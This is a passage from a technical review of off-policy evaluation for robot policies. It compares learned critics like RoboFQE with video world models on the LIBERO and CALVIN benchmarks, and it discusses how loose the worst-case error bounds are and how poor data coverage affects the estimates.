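A conventional simulator can also predict real performance well, as one did for six versions of a robot policy in *Physical AI*. That test included no critic, so it doesn't show which approach is better. Someone has to reconstruct the scene to build such a simulator, while a critic needs only the log and a way to query the policy.

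### Critics and world models on longer tasks

Deng and colleagues ran larger tests in simulation, with four sets of ten tasks each from the LIBERO benchmark. Tasks could run for up to 220 steps in the Spatial set and 520 in the Long set. At γ = 0.99, RoboFQE's relative error was between 2.3% and 5.6% on all four sets. Cosmos 2.5-AC, the best of the world models, had an error of about 8% on the three shorter sets and 54% on Long.

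Part of that jump comes from measuring error relative to the true return. Success on Long typically took about 270 steps, and discounting gives a success that late a weight of only 0.067. The true return was therefore 0.029, compared with 0.237 on Spatial. The world model's absolute error was slightly smaller on Long, at about 0.016, than on Spatial, at about 0.020.

Better evidence that world models get worse over long tasks comes from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot attempts five subtasks in a row. Deng and colleagues evaluated one policy on this benchmark without discounting. The table shows the share of attempts that completed at least the given number of subtasks.

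| Subtasks completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy run in the simulator | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| RoboFQE's estimate | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Ctrl-World's estimate | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A world model generates each stretch of video from the previous one, so mistakes in the images accumulate and later subtasks start from scenes that no longer look right. A critic generates no images, but its estimates can also become less accurate on long tasks. RoboFQE's estimate was nearly exact for the first subtask and 0.22 too low for all five. The researchers attribute this to the log containing few examples of the situations that arise after several successes in a row.

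Recordings that stop too early can cause a similar underestimate. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) notes that a log may not distinguish a failed attempt from one that ran out of time, and that real robot policies often keep trying until they succeed or someone stops them. If the critic learns that every unfinished episode is worth nothing, it undervalues policies that would have recovered.

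### Patients, users and language-model agents

None of these studies checked a critic's estimate against outcomes for real patients, recommender users or language-model agents, so their error figures may not apply to those settings.

In medicine, checking an estimate would require treating patients according to the policy. Rhee's stroke study used only past records, so the error in its estimate is unknown. The benchmarks also give the critic correct rewards and complete states, while hospital records may not include the reason a doctor chose a treatment.

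Recommendation platforms are in a better position because they already run live tests on the few candidate policies that pass offline screening. Comparing the estimates with the live results would measure the error, but only for those policies. Their estimates would tend to be too high for the reasons given in the previous section, so the comparison would not show how accurate estimates are across all candidates.

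In 2019, Voloshin and colleagues suggested dialogue as a useful test for language models, because a conversation involves more than one decision but fewer than a typical Atari game.

### How loose the worst-case bounds were

The bounds that an analyst could compute in advance were usually much larger than the observed errors. Consider the two walking-robot tasks in Fu and colleagues' benchmark that have 200,000 logged records each. Suppose that coverage is perfect, that the function class contains only a million functions, and that the unspecified constant in Jiang and Xie's guarantee is 1. With 95% confidence and γ = 0.995, the guarantee then limits the error in the return to

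(1/0.005²) × √( ln(10⁶/0.05) / 200,000 ) ≈ 367.

The largest possible return is 200, so this limit is useless even under generous assumptions. A realistic neural network class contains far more than a million functions, which would push the limit higher. The two versions of FQE were off by 7 to 28 on these tasks.

The bound is loose because it overstates how large the Bellman errors are likely to be and assumes that they all push the estimate in the same direction. The effective horizon does not add to the looseness, because the telescoping identity is exact. An error of 12.7, the median for the distributional version of FQE, corresponds to an average Bellman error of about 0.06 per step along π's path.

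The real robot test suggests that some errors cancelled. The model that labelled the episodes was wrong about 16.7% of them. If it had been wrong equally often about the target policies' episodes, and always in the same direction, the labels alone would have shifted the estimated success rate by 0.167, but the typical error was 0.047. Bounds aren't always this loose. Critics that Fujimoto and colleagues trained by Bellman residual minimization came within a factor of three of the worst case.

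As theory predicts, critic-based estimates were inaccurate where coverage was poor. When Deng and colleagues retrained their critic on the LIBERO demonstrations alone, almost all of which end in success, the relative error rose from 2–6% to 19–31%. A critic trained on hardly any failures has little basis for predicting one, so it overestimates the performance of policies that often fail.

They also used their critic to evaluate a policy that acts at random and never succeeds. The density ratio for such a policy is practically unlimited, so the standard bound allows almost any error. On Spatial, the critic estimated the random policy's return at 0.18 to 0.25, depending on the task, while a trained policy's true average was 0.20. Adding this one policy to the comparison reduced the correlation between estimated and true returns from 0.93 to 0.54. On two other sets of tasks, the estimates for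 the random policy reached 0.55.

Voloshin and colleagues started with short episodes and similar policies. Lengthening the episodes alone reduced accuracy about 10-fold, while making the policies more different reduced it about 100-fold. They chose the two changes to give the same largest possible importance weight for a whole episode, so a bound based on that weight would have implied that the two problems were equally hard.
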